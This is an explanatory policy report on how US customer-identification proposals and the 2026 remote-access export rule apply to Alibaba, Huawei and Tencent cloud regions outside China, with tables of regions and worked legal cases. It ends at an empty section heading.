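# Chinese cloud providers' overseas regions and the reach of US know-your-customer rules

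## Cloud regions, rented computing power and the three things a rule can attach to

The Chinese technology companies Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent rent out computing power from data centers in China, Southeast Asia, the Middle East and elsewhere. Customers use these computers over the internet, and a customer who rents enough of the right ones can train a large AI model. Western governments want to know about the largest training runs, partly because a very capable model might help someone mount cyberattacks or develop weapons. The US government also wants to keep Chinese developers from training such models on American chips.

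Two American measures come closest to covering Chinese cloud providers' overseas business. The infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) proposal, which the US Commerce Department published in January 2024, would make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. The remote access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires a license when a foreign data center supplies Chinese companies with a large amount of computing power from American chips. Other laws impose duties on the developers of large models, wherever the servers are.

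### What a customer rents

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) means renting servers, storage and networking remotely. *Infrastructure as a Service (IaaS)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as a service in which the customer controls the operating system and applications but does not manage the underlying infrastructure. A customer can rent part of one machine or a hall of whole machines reserved for its sole use. In either case, the provider can run the service without knowing what the customer's software is for.

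A cloud region is a named location where a cloud provider offers services from one or more data centers, which it may own or lease. An accelerator is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Huawei Ascend. A region on a provider's map is weak evidence of AI training there, because a region can serve websites and databases without any accelerators.

Rules use two measures of size that are easy to confuse. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and laws on developers set thresholds such as 10^25 or 10^26. Total processing performance (TPP) measures the power of a chip and is roughly its peak trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A group's aggregate TPP is the sum for all the controlled chips in it. The remote access rule applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The Vanguard USA's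 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relying on TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, which works out to about 16,000 TPP per chip.

Training compute relates to TPP roughly as kilowatt-hours relate to kilowatts. A cluster just under a capacity threshold can pass a training threshold if it runs for long enough. A cluster far above the capacity threshold may never train anything, because its owner uses it to answer users' queries to finished models.

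### The parties to one training job

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a language model but has no suitable chips. This company, the developer, assembles the data, writes the training code and keeps the finished model. It signs a contract with a cloud provider, which gives it an account and access to a cluster. The provider may own the cluster's servers or rent them from another company. The server owner may also own the building, or it may lease space, power and cooling from a landlord, which is called co-location. The server owner gets the chips from a chip supplier, often through a server maker or distributor. The government of the host state, where the servers are located, can set terms for imports, construction and electricity.

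Any of these parties may be Chinese, American or neither, and contracts that mix nationalities already exist. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, gives two examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. In the other example, the customer was itself a Chinese cloud company. Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract in December 2025 with a cloud company in Japan to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Because a company can be the provider in one contract and the customer in another, a rule that applies to "the provider" has to specify which contract it covers.

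INF Tech and Tencent bought what lawyers call remote access, which is the use of computing power from chips in another company's data center without receiving the chips. In May 2026, Tan described such rentals as perfectly legal under US law. The US export agency now maintains that its rules have covered them since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open amusement.

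The developer knows everything about a run. The cloud provider knows who pays, how many accelerators it has rented out and for how long. Tan observes that providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, although they have the technical means. A co-location landlord would know little beyond how much power the tenant uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, treats identity verification, workload classification and compute accounting as separate technical problems. A provider could know who its customer is but not whether the job is a training run. It could also know that the job is a training run but see only part of it, since a developer can spread the work over several clusters to hide the total.

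### What a legal duty can attach to

A government that wants to impose a duty somewhere on this chain has to choose what triggers it. Three possible triggers matter for the Chinese clouds: the cloud provider's nationality, the chip's origin, and the model's developer or the market where that developer offers it.

The IaaS proposal attaches to the provider's nationality. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require any "United States person" that offers IaaS to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it, and to make its foreign resellers do the same. This approach is attractive because a government has the most control over its own companies. But the proposal on its face does not apply to non-US providers, as a client note on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, pointed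 out at the time.

American law reaches much further when it attaches to the chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US export controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to goods, software and technology with civilian and military uses. The EAR cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within a single foreign country. A company that has never done business in America can therefore still need an American license to pass on an Nvidia server. The EAR are strictest toward Country Group D:5, their list of countries under US arms embargo. The group includes China, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that China includes Hong Kong for this purpose. The chip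 rules name Macau separately.

For years this method did not cover rented computing power, because the EAR governed things that moved. BIS had advised that a company providing computational capacity was outside the EAR because it ships nothing to the user, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The remote access rule still attaches to the chip, but it adds duties about what happens to the chip's computing power after the chip is supplied. Those duties fall on companies that supply the hardware and on companies that hold it later, such as data center operators outside the United States.

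A law can also apply to whoever develops the model or offers it to the public, regardless of where the servers are, who made the chips or who owns the building. The European Union's AI Act works this way for models on the Union's market. Such a law needs some connection between the developer and the jurisdiction, and there may be none if the company neither operates nor sells there.

The American measures also determine a company's nationality differently. In its 2024 IaaS proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would not count a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company as a US provider, so nationality depends on the legal entity. For chips, it depends on the ultimate parent. The BIS *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent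 has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company itself is elsewhere, as with a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.

### A Chinese developer on a Chinese cloud in Malaysia

Now suppose the Shanghai developer rents its accelerators from a Chinese cloud provider's region in Malaysia, for a run that is large by any of the usual thresholds.

A US rule that attaches to the provider's nationality does not reach a Chinese cloud provider, because it is not a US person. The IaaS proposal would apply to it only if it were reselling capacity from an American cloud company.

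If a rule attaches to the chip's origin, whether it applies depends on which chips the servers contain. If the Chinese provider bought advanced Nvidia chips for itself, its supplier has needed a license since November 2023 because the provider is headquartered in China. If a Malaysian company owns the servers and rents them to the Chinese provider, the remote access rule requires a license once the capacity passes 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The rule covers both direct and indirect access, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), so using an intermediary does not avoid the requirement. If the servers contain Huawei Ascend chips, a rule based on American origin does not apply. Whether US export law covers Chinese accelerators on some other ground is a separate and harder question.

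If a rule attaches to the market, whether it applies depends on where the developer offers the finished model. A developer that offers its model in Europe may have to give European authorities information about it, but a law about the European market doesn't apply to a model offered only to customers in China.

The table varies one fact at a time. All the answers are for Nvidia capacity above the remote access rule's threshold, and the first column of answers shows what would apply if the IaaS proposal were law.

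| The run in Malaysia | Provider's nationality | Origin of the chip | Developer or market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese cloud, Nvidia chips, model offered only in China | No duty | License needed | No duty |
| Same, but the model is also offered in the EU | No duty | License needed | Developer may have to report |
| Same as the top row, but with Huawei Ascend chips | No duty | No American chip to follow | No duty |
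| Same as the top row, but the provider is a US company | Provider identifies the customer and reports the run | License needed | No duty |
| Same as the top row, but the provider is a US company's foreign subsidiary | No duty | License needed | No duty |

### Who must tell whom

A government learns different things under a rule marked "license needed" than under one marked "reports the run." The question for each rule is whether anyone is legally required to tell an authority in the United States, the European Union or an allied Western country that a training run above some large compute threshold, on accelerators rented abroad, is planned, under way or finished.

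Two sources of knowledge fall outside it. A Western government may learn something from its intelligence services or from newspapers, such as the *Wall Street Journal*'s report on INF Tech, without anyone being required to tell it. A duty may also require disclosure to a non-Western government. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysian officials could use such figures to see where a large run is possible, but Washington or Brussels would receive them only if Malaysia chose to share them.

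A rule can do four things to a training run, and it may do any one of them alone.

A rule can forbid the transaction. Under the IaaS proposal, for example, the Secretary of Commerce could, after finding a pattern of malicious cyber activity, bar American cloud companies from keeping accounts for particular foreign persons or for persons in particular countries.

A rule can require a license, which means the transaction cannot proceed without permission. How much this differs from a ban depends on how officials review applications. If they start from a presumption of denial, it hardly differs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) commits the agency to deciding applications under the remote access rule case by case.

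A rule can require identification, which means the supplier must find out who the customer is and keep the proof, though the government may never see the file. Under the remote access rule, BIS expects exporters to hold records of a foreign data center's KYC checks, including whether persons from D:5 countries or Macau own or control its customers. An exporter that cannot get this information has to resolve the matter before it ships. Identification can also be a condition of a license. When BIS revised its policy on chip exports to China in January 2026, the conditions in the Federal Register included "rigorous" KYC procedures by the recipient, to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

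Finally, a rule can require someone to report a particular event to an authority. The IaaS proposal would require a provider to report any transaction it knows of that could allow a foreign person to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber use. At a minimum, the report would name the person and disclose the existence of the training run. BIS proposed to count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a provider could not avoid the duty by ignoring warning signs.

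The IaaS proposal would therefore require no license for an American cloud company to rent to a Chinese developer, so long as the company identified the customer and reported the training run. The remote access rule instead requires a license to supply computing power to a Chinese company, whether that company trains models with it or only runs them, with an exception for the recommender systems of online shops and social media. The license applicant tells BIS which company will get the computing power and how much, but need not report that a training run has begun or how many operations it will take, unless officials ask for this or make it a condition of the license. An operator that ignores the license requirement breaks American law without anyone having reported a run.

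## The US customer-identification proposal and why it stops at US providers

The IaaS proposal began as a measure against hackers. Foreign attackers rent servers from American cloud companies, use them against American targets, and move to new accounts before investigators can obtain the records of the old ones. Some rent through foreign resellers, who may not track their customers' identities. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules to address the problem. Section 1 called for American IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Section 2 called for a power to restrict or cut off foreigners who use American servers for cyberattacks.

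The 2021 order gave Commerce 180 days to propose a rule, but in September 2021 the department published only an advance notice, which asks the public for ideas before there is a draft. According to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that follows federal security rules, the draft did not reach the White House for review until August 2023. It was still under review on 30 October, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2(c) of that order directed Commerce to require American IaaS providers to report foreign customers who train large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks, and section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to foreign resellers. Section 4.2(a) separately covered reports by American developers on their own models. The government's regulatory agenda for autumn 2023 still described the draft as carrying out only the 2021 order, so the requirement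 to report AI training was probably a late addition to a rule about hacking.

In October 2023, researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made a similar case in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowing the idea of customer checks from banking.

The January 2024 proposal would carry out both orders. The orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives a president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. Commerce would put the new rules in title 15, part 7, subpart D of the Code of Federal Regulations, alongside its rules on information technology supply chains. The export controls on chips are elsewhere in the code.

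### Identifying the customer

Section 7.302 of the proposed rule would require every American provider to have a written Customer Identification Program suited to its size, services and risks. A company that only resells another American provider's service could adopt that provider's program. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* reproduces the full text.

The provider would first have to find out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, the rule would not apply to the account. A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. The rule would therefore cover a Delaware company if a Shanghai resident who is not a US person owned 30 percent of it. If five such investors each owned 20 percent, none would be a beneficial owner through shareholding alone, and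 the provider would have to ask whether any of them exercised substantial control.

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it will use the service;
- for a company, where it is incorporated and who its beneficial owners are;
- the means and source of payment, down to the card number or cryptocurrency wallet;
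- an email address and telephone number;
- the IP addresses from which the customer uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

The Bureau of Industry and Security left out national identification numbers because it thought that checking them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

The provider would then have to verify this information, using documents, other methods or both, until it could form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. BIS would let the provider choose which documents to use. The program would also have to set out what happens when verification fails, including when to refuse or close an account, and what a customer may do while the provider is still checking. The text is somewhat inconsistent on timing, since it calls for verification before an account opens but also allows restricted use during the checks.

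Providers would have to keep the records for at least two years after the account was closed or the customer last used it, so that investigators could ask for them. Each provider would also have to send Commerce an annual certification describing its checks and the tools it uses to detect a large training run. The certification would give the number of customers, list the provider's foreign resellers and say how many foreign accounts it has not verified. Commerce could demand a copy of the provider's written program within ten days, carry out its own assessments and request an audit.

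A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification program if it ran a program to deter abuse instead. It would have to look for warning signs in its accounts, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual activity, and respond to them. The Secretary of Commerce would decide after consulting the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. Cooperating with law enforcement or joining an industry consortium on detection would count in the provider's favor. An exempt provider would still be subject to the training report requirement.

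Section 7.307 would let the Secretary of Commerce impose "special measures" that bar foreign customers or place conditions on their accounts. To act against a whole country, the Secretary would have to find that a significant number of people there offer or obtain American IaaS for cyberattacks. A measure would last up to 365 days unless the Secretary extended it. The proposal is inconsistent about when a measure would take effect. The date is 30 days after publication according to the preamble, but no earlier than 180 days after the determination according to the regulatory text. Training a large model would not in itself be grounds for a special measure, although Commerce could review the transaction under its existing supply-chain rules.

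### Reporting a training run

Section 7.308 requires reports of any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential cyber uses. This includes proposed transactions as well as completed ones, so a report could be due before training begins.

BIS gave four examples. In the simplest, a foreign company agrees to train a model on an American provider's servers, and the model's specifications meet the technical conditions. In the second, an American company invests in a foreign developer, pays partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train such a model. In the third, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client and realizes partway through that the model will meet the conditions. In the fourth, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on equipment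 in someone else's building, and the American company, not the building's owner, has to report.

In all four, the American company knows or has reason to believe what kind of model is involved. A customer that rents a thousand machines without explaining why is a harder case, and the proposal does little about it beyond the annual description of detection tools. BIS asked commenters which warning signs, if any, should create a presumption that a foreign customer is training a reportable model, but it did not propose any.

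The proposal also put off deciding how large a model must be to count. It defines a "large AI model" as one that could aid or automate activities such as finding software vulnerabilities, and that has either the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model" or other "technical parameters of concern." A dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data, works across many contexts, and performs well (or could easily be modified to perform well) at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. A provider could not apply most of these tests to a model that does not exist yet. In practice, whether a model counts would depend on technical conditions that Commerce would publish later as interpretive rules. These could include an amount of training compute, but the proposal gives no figure. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security referred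 to the criteria in Order 14110 "or otherwise determined by the Secretary."

The provider would have 15 calendar days to report, counted from the transaction or from when it learned of it. The report would identify the customer and its ultimate owner in much the same detail as the account checks. It would also give:

- the estimated number of operations in the training run;
- the expected start and completion dates;
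- information on training practices, including the model of accelerator;
- the arrangements for protecting the trained model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its output;
- any security incident in the past four years in which someone gained unauthorized access to weights or source code.

A provider could work out some of this alone. If it knows how many accelerators a customer has and for how long, it can calculate an upper limit on the operations. It would have to ask the customer about security incidents, and probably about the plan for the run. BIS could then ask for more information, and the provider would have another 15 days to answer.

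The provider could keep serving the customer after reporting. If it failed to report, it would risk a civil penalty of $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Anyone who willfully broke the rules could face a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

### Four cases

Two definitions mainly determine who has these duties. A "United States Infrastructure as a Service provider" is "any United States person that offers any Infrastructure as a Service product." US persons include American citizens and permanent residents, entities organized under American law and their foreign branches, and any person located in the United States. A "foreign reseller" is "a foreign person who has established an Infrastructure as a Service Account" to resell the service "in whole or in part, to a third party."

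The identification duties are also limited to US IaaS products, meaning those that a US person owns or that operate on US territory. BIS defined IaaS broadly enough to include free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks, so a company could have to run identity checks even if it rents out no accelerators.

Suppose the Shanghai developer rents accelerators in an American cloud company's Singapore region. If the American company signs the contract itself or through a foreign branch, it is a US provider and has all the duties described above. Those duties may not apply if a Singapore subsidiary signs, because the Bureau of Industry and Security would not count it as a US provider. Commenters on the 2021 notice argued that covering foreign subsidiaries would exceed Order 13984.

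A US provider's foreign subsidiary might still come under the rule indirectly if it holds an account with its parent and resells the parent's computing power. It would then appear to fit the definition of a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to obtain customer checks and training reports from it. BIS did not address this possibility when it discussed subsidiaries, so the question is open. A subsidiary that owns its servers and signs its own contracts would be outside the rule. An American cloud company could therefore keep much of its foreign business outside the rule by having such subsidiaries own the equipment and deal with the customers.

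None of the proposed customer-identification duties would apply to an Alibaba Cloud region in Singapore if the company offering the service is organized in China or Singapore and no US person owns the service. If Alibaba also resold capacity from an American provider, it would be a foreign reseller for that capacity only.

A Chinese cloud provider's subsidiary organized under American law is a US person regardless of who owns it, and its servers in Virginia are on American territory. It would have to identify the Shanghai developer and report the training run to Commerce, so a Chinese-owned company in Virginia would have duties that an American-owned company in Singapore might escape. If the Chinese parent sold the Virginia capacity under its own contracts, it would be a foreign reseller of its subsidiary's service. The subsidiary would then have to make its parent run customer checks and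 stop supplying the parent if it refused, which is hard to imagine.

The reseller provisions were written for cases such as a Malaysian company reselling a US cloud. The Malaysian company would file nothing with Commerce directly. Its American supplier could do business with it only if it kept a customer-identification program, which the supplier would have to certify to Commerce every year. If the supplier knew that the reseller had left a failure uncorrected, the supplier would have 30 days to end the relationship.

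If the Shanghai developer trained a large model through this reseller, the reseller would have to tell the American provider within 15 days, and the provider would have to file a report with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. The rule would not cover servers that the Malaysian company owned. It also would not cover capacity that the company rented from an American company's foreign subsidiary, if the subsidiary owned the servers and was not reselling for its parent.

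### Why not foreign clouds, and what the commenters said

BIS limited the proposal to American providers because both orders were about American cloud services. This made some sense for the original purpose, since a government that wants to trace attacks launched from American servers can start with the companies that run them. It makes less sense for monitoring AI training, because a model trained in an Alibaba region can be just as capable as one trained on an American cloud.

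Some of the 21 comments on the 2021 notice had already included a prediction that the threat of special measures would lose American providers business, because foreign customers might move to companies headquartered elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in 2024 that it had drawn on the Treasury Department's sanctions procedures, among other sources, and had tried to minimize the cost to American businesses. The proposed text would also require the Secretary to consider whether a special measure would put American providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. This is a fair answer for special measures, since the government would impose them one at a time. The proposal requires no similar balancing for the customer checks or the training report, which would apply all the time.

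Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made the objection more precisely in their response to the 2024 proposal. They supported customer identification as an important step but wanted BIS to hold off on requiring the training report until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. They argued that non-US providers are outside BIS's jurisdiction, and that reporting duties on American providers alone could push AI developers, good and bad, toward foreign ones. They also asked BIS to clarify what risk the reports were meant to address, and to set a compute threshold and adjust it over time.

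Their point about jurisdiction holds for a rule on cloud providers, though BIS has since used export controls to reach foreign data centers through the American chips inside them. Nobody knows how many customers would leave, because the rule has never been in force. An identity check that BIS expects to take a provider's employee about 20 minutes gives an ordinary business little reason to switch clouds. A foreign company training a very large model would have a stronger reason, since its provider would have to tell the US government how big the run is, when it will finish and whether anyone has stolen the developer's weights before. The losses would probably be heaviest among these developers, the customers Commerce most wanted to hear about.

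Industry and think-tank comments also raised issues other than competition. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the effect on internet companies, users' privacy and the national security that the rule was supposed to protect. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, agreed with the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but argued that deficiencies in the proposed solutions would make them ineffective. One reason to expect this, which some commenters gave in 2021, is that malicious actors know how to get around identity checks.

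BIS's estimate of the rule's cost ranges from about $271,000 to $171.7 million a year, mainly because the bureau did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low figure counts 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though BIS thought most of them would probably not be affected. BIS also assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 covered accounts a year, which looks low for the four large providers that BIS says dominate the market. The estimate does not include revenue lost to foreign clouds.

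### Where the proposal stands

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. Commerce normally answers comments when it issues a final rule, but there is no sign that it has issued one. AGORA's entry, based on a copy from March 2025, listed the measure as proposed and not enacted. BIS expected to give providers about a year to comply after a final rule.

By then the proposal had lost part of its legal basis. President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended its instructions to require training reports and to extend identity checks to foreign resellers.

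Order 13984, issued in 2021, did not depend on the AI order. It relies on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that dates from 2015 and that the president has extended to 1 April 2027, according to PRIA's summary, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). Commerce could therefore still finalize the customer checks and special measures on their original basis. It could probably defend some checks on resellers' customers too, because Order 13984 refers to verifying the identity of a foreign "lessee or sub-lessee."

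The training report would be harder to keep. Order 13984 gives Commerce broad authority to make rules that carry out the order's purposes, as Chemical Facility Security News pointed out, but those purposes concern malicious cyber activity on American servers. Training a model that might later help an attacker is at best indirectly related to that. A new executive order or an act of Congress would be a safer legal basis.

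Commerce does not seem to be treating the IaaS proposal as a priority. The federal government posted its 2026 regulatory agenda on 3 July, according to LeadingAge, a trade association. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2026 lists three planned BIS actions: replacing a Biden-era rule on AI chip exports, creating a process for adding products to the copper tariffs, and loosening export controls on drones. The statement omits the IaaS proposal, but it covers only the department's most important plans, so the omission does not show that Commerce has withdrawn the proposal.

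## Where Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent operate cloud regions outside China

Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent list at least 45 cloud regions outside mainland China and Hong Kong. Only four are in the United States, where Alibaba and Tencent each have one region in Silicon Valley and one in Virginia. The proposed US know-your-customer rule for infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers would have little direct effect on the regions elsewhere.

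### What the companies list

Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones. Tencent Cloud's *Regions and Zones* defines these as physical data centers with separate power supplies and networks, so that a fault in one zone does not bring down another.

The table gives the number of zones in each region, with the opening year in parentheses where a company or news report gives one. The Alibaba column follows Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and zones* as of July 2026, plus a region that launched in August 2026, according to W.Media's *Alibaba Cloud's first South American region goes online in Brazil* (2026). The Tencent column follows the list Tencent Cloud had online in November 2026, and the Huawei column follows Huawei Cloud's itemized list from June 2025.

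| Area | Alibaba Cloud | Huawei Cloud | Tencent Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | Singapore 4; Kuala Lumpur 3 (2017); Johor 2 (2026); Jakarta 3; Bangkok 2; Manila 2 | Singapore 4 (by 2019); Bangkok 3 (by 2019); Jakarta 3; Manila 3 | Singapore 4; Bangkok 3 (by 2021); Jakarta 3; Johor 2 (2026) |
| Middle East | Dubai 2; Riyadh 2 | Riyadh 3 (2023); Istanbul 3 (2023) | Riyadh 2 (by early 2026) |
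| Other Asia | Tokyo 5; Seoul 2 | None | Tokyo 2 (by 2021); Osaka 1 (2026); Seoul 2 |
| Europe | Frankfurt 3; London 2; Paris 2 (2026) | Dublin 2 | Frankfurt 3 (by 2021) |
| Africa | None | Johannesburg 3; Cairo 1 (2024) | None |
| Americas | Silicon Valley 2; Virginia 2; Mexico 2 (2025); Brazil (2026) | Mexico City 4, in two regions; São Paulo 3; Santiago 2; Lima 2; Buenos Aires 1 | Silicon Valley 2; Virginia 2; São Paulo 1; Querétaro 1 (2026) |

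Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent all have regions in Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Saudi Arabia, Mexico and Brazil. About 40 percent of Alibaba's and Tencent's zones are outside mainland China and Hong Kong. Huawei's share is hard to work out because the company itemized only 76 of its claimed 96 zones in its 2025 list. By November 2026, Huawei Cloud's *Global Layout* gave a total of 103 zones in 34 regions, with a note that "partner cloud nodes" could change.

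These totals don't reliably show growth. Tencent had 27 regions and 66 zones in June 2021 (He, 2021, *Tencent Cloud spreads its coverage to 27 regions globally*). Five years later it again reported 66 zones, but in only 23 regions, and by November 2026 it had 70 zones in 25 regions. Alibaba's total fell from 32 regions in June 2026 to 31 in September, although it opened the Brazilian region in between. The total probably fell because Alibaba was closing two small regions in Nanjing and Fuzhou.

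Announced plans are even less reliable. In September 2025, Alibaba Cloud (2025) said it would open its first data centers in Brazil, France and the Netherlands within a year. It opened the French and Brazilian ones, but a year later the Dutch ones were still only planned. Alibaba Cloud (2026) now says it will open its first regions in the Netherlands, Türkiye and Finland by about September 2027, and add capacity in Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, France and Hong Kong.

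In 2025 Alibaba committed about $53 billion over three years to AI and cloud infrastructure, and it now aims for more than 20 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032, according to ITPro's *Alibaba Cloud eyes European gains in global infrastructure build-out*. Both figures are worldwide totals with no separate overseas share. Since about 60 percent of Alibaba's zones are in China, most of the money may well be spent there.

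### The Gulf

Saudi Arabia is the only Gulf state where all three companies have a region. Huawei opened a Riyadh data center in 2023 and planned to invest $400 million in its Saudi cloud region by 2028, according to TrendForce's *Huawei and China's Cloud Giants Reportedly Gain Ground in Middle East* (2025), which draws on Reuters and the technology publication Rest of World. TrendForce counts four Huawei cloud facilities in the country, while Huawei lists three zones. Both numbers may be right, since a zone can contain more than one data center.

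Tencent announced its Saudi region in 2025 and had listed both planned zones by February 2026. On 1 September 2026, it signed a memorandum of understanding with a Saudi company, Nourah Information Technology, to explore working together on cloud computing and AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*. The memorandum is not evidence of new servers. Alibaba marks its Riyadh region as a "Partner Region" but does not name the partner.

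Only Alibaba lists a region in the United Arab Emirates. It opened a second data center in Dubai in October 2025, according to the *Alibaba* entry in Baxtel's data center directory. Tencent announced in March 2024 that it would expand into Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, but its November 2026 list has no Emirati region. Chinese cloud companies can also do business in the Gulf through local telecom operators. TrendForce names STC, e& enterprise, du, Zain, Omantel and Ooredoo as partners.

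### Southeast Asia

Malaysia has had the most new construction. Alibaba has operated there since 2017 and opened a second cloud region in June 2026 in Johor, across the strait from Singapore. Alibaba Cloud now has five data centers in the country, its largest presence in Southeast Asia. It counts the Johor region as part of its $53 billion program but does not give a separate figure for it.

Tencent also chose Johor, announcing in August that it "will establish" a region of up to three zones there (Tencent Cloud, 2026). On the same day, a Tencent executive told reporters that two of the zones were already running, according to Bernama's *Tencent Cloud Establishes Its First Malaysian Cloud Region In Johor*. He called Malaysia a hub for the company's business across Southeast Asia and said its energy supply was one of the attractions. Tencent had already launched a data center in Cyberjaya,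 near Kuala Lumpur, in 2024 with a local company, Global Resources Management, according to the encyclopedia article *Tencent Cloud*.

Huawei lists no region in Malaysia, but it built what it calls a "local cloud" there with partners, so counting regions would miss its Malaysian business. The same is true of Nigeria, where Huawei upgraded a local cloud for AI in August 2026, according to Huawei Cloud's *Press Releases*.

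Each company has three zones in Jakarta, Indonesia. Huawei Cloud has an AI partnership with the mobile operator Telkomsel and a joint content delivery service with Telkom. Both are agreements to sell services together, and neither shows who owns the buildings Huawei uses in Jakarta.

Thailand and Singapore are among the older locations. Huawei had three zones in Singapore and two in Thailand in 2019, according to China Daily's *Huawei plans cloud computing nodes in Brazil and Chile*. Huawei claims to have been the first international public cloud company with data centers in Thailand, where it now has three zones. Tencent added its second Bangkok zone in 2021 and has since added a third. Each of the three companies has four zones in Singapore, where Alibaba Cloud has its international headquarters.

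### Buildings, halls and partners' servers

A cloud company may own a region's data centers, lease halls for its own servers, or provide only the software and the brand while a local partner provides the building and perhaps the servers. As an example of the partner model, ByteDance's cloud arm, BytePlus, announced a Saudi region in September 2026 that will use the existing data centers of Mobily, a Saudi telecom operator. Alibaba's partner region in Riyadh may work similarly. Tencent's website also has a heading for partner regions. The region lists of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent do not distinguish between buildings they own and halls they lease, and an announcement of a "new data center" can mean either.

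The US license requirement for a region's Nvidia chips depends on who owns the servers. Two regions under different requirements could look the same to a customer choosing from a menu.

### Where customers can rent accelerators

Alibaba warns customers that not every product is available in every region, so a company that wants to train a model needs to know which regions have accelerators for rent, what type they are and how many there are.

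Huawei has been the most specific about location. It introduced its AI Compute Service in Hong Kong, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore in 2025, according to Huawei Cloud's *Correcting and Replacing*, a corrected 2026 press release. The version Huawei presented in China in September 2025 runs on CloudMatrix384, a system that links 384 accelerator cards, according to Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries*. The 2026 release does not specify the hardware at the four locations, so it does not establish that each has a CloudMatrix384. A newer product, the AI Cluster Service, was due to go on sale overseas on 30 November 2026.

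The same release has the clearest public example of a training run on one of these services. iFLYTEK, a Chinese speech technology company that began its overseas expansion in Singapore in 2023, used Huawei's service to train a large language model. Huawei set up the resources within two weeks, and the training ran for 60 days without interruption. This is good evidence that Huawei rents out accelerators for training as well as for answering users' queries. The length of the run gives little indication of its size, which also depends on the number of accelerators used. Huawei does not state which country the servers were in.

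Alibaba's announcements are vaguer. Its June 2026 release on new zones in France, Japan, Malaysia and Mexico lists general computing, storage, networking and databases, but names no accelerator. The release also offers Japanese customers Model Studio, a service that runs Alibaba's finished models for them, which requires accelerators but is not training. *International Expansion a Key Focus for Chinese Cloud Providers*, by the consultancy ABI Research, goes further. It describes planned Alibaba data centers in Mexico, Malaysia, Thailand, South Korea and the Philippines as AI-focused and part of the company's high-performance computing resources, but gives no chip types or quantities.

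Tencent promotes its Johor region for "AI-powered workflows" and data-heavy applications. These terms are vague, and the company's published list of zones has no information on accelerators.

Hürriyet Daily News reports that Alibaba warned on 19 November 2026 that the new remote access rule could affect some of its overseas data center plans, which suggests that the planned centers would not hold only ordinary servers or Chinese chips. A day earlier, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that Chinese companies would all have less advanced computing power, regardless of when they had started "leasing or building capacities outside of China." He expected delays in training the next versions of Tencent's models. At least part of Tencent's training therefore seems to depend on computing power abroad, though some or all of that computing power may be in rented data centers that don't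 appear on Tencent's region lists.

### Customers and market shares

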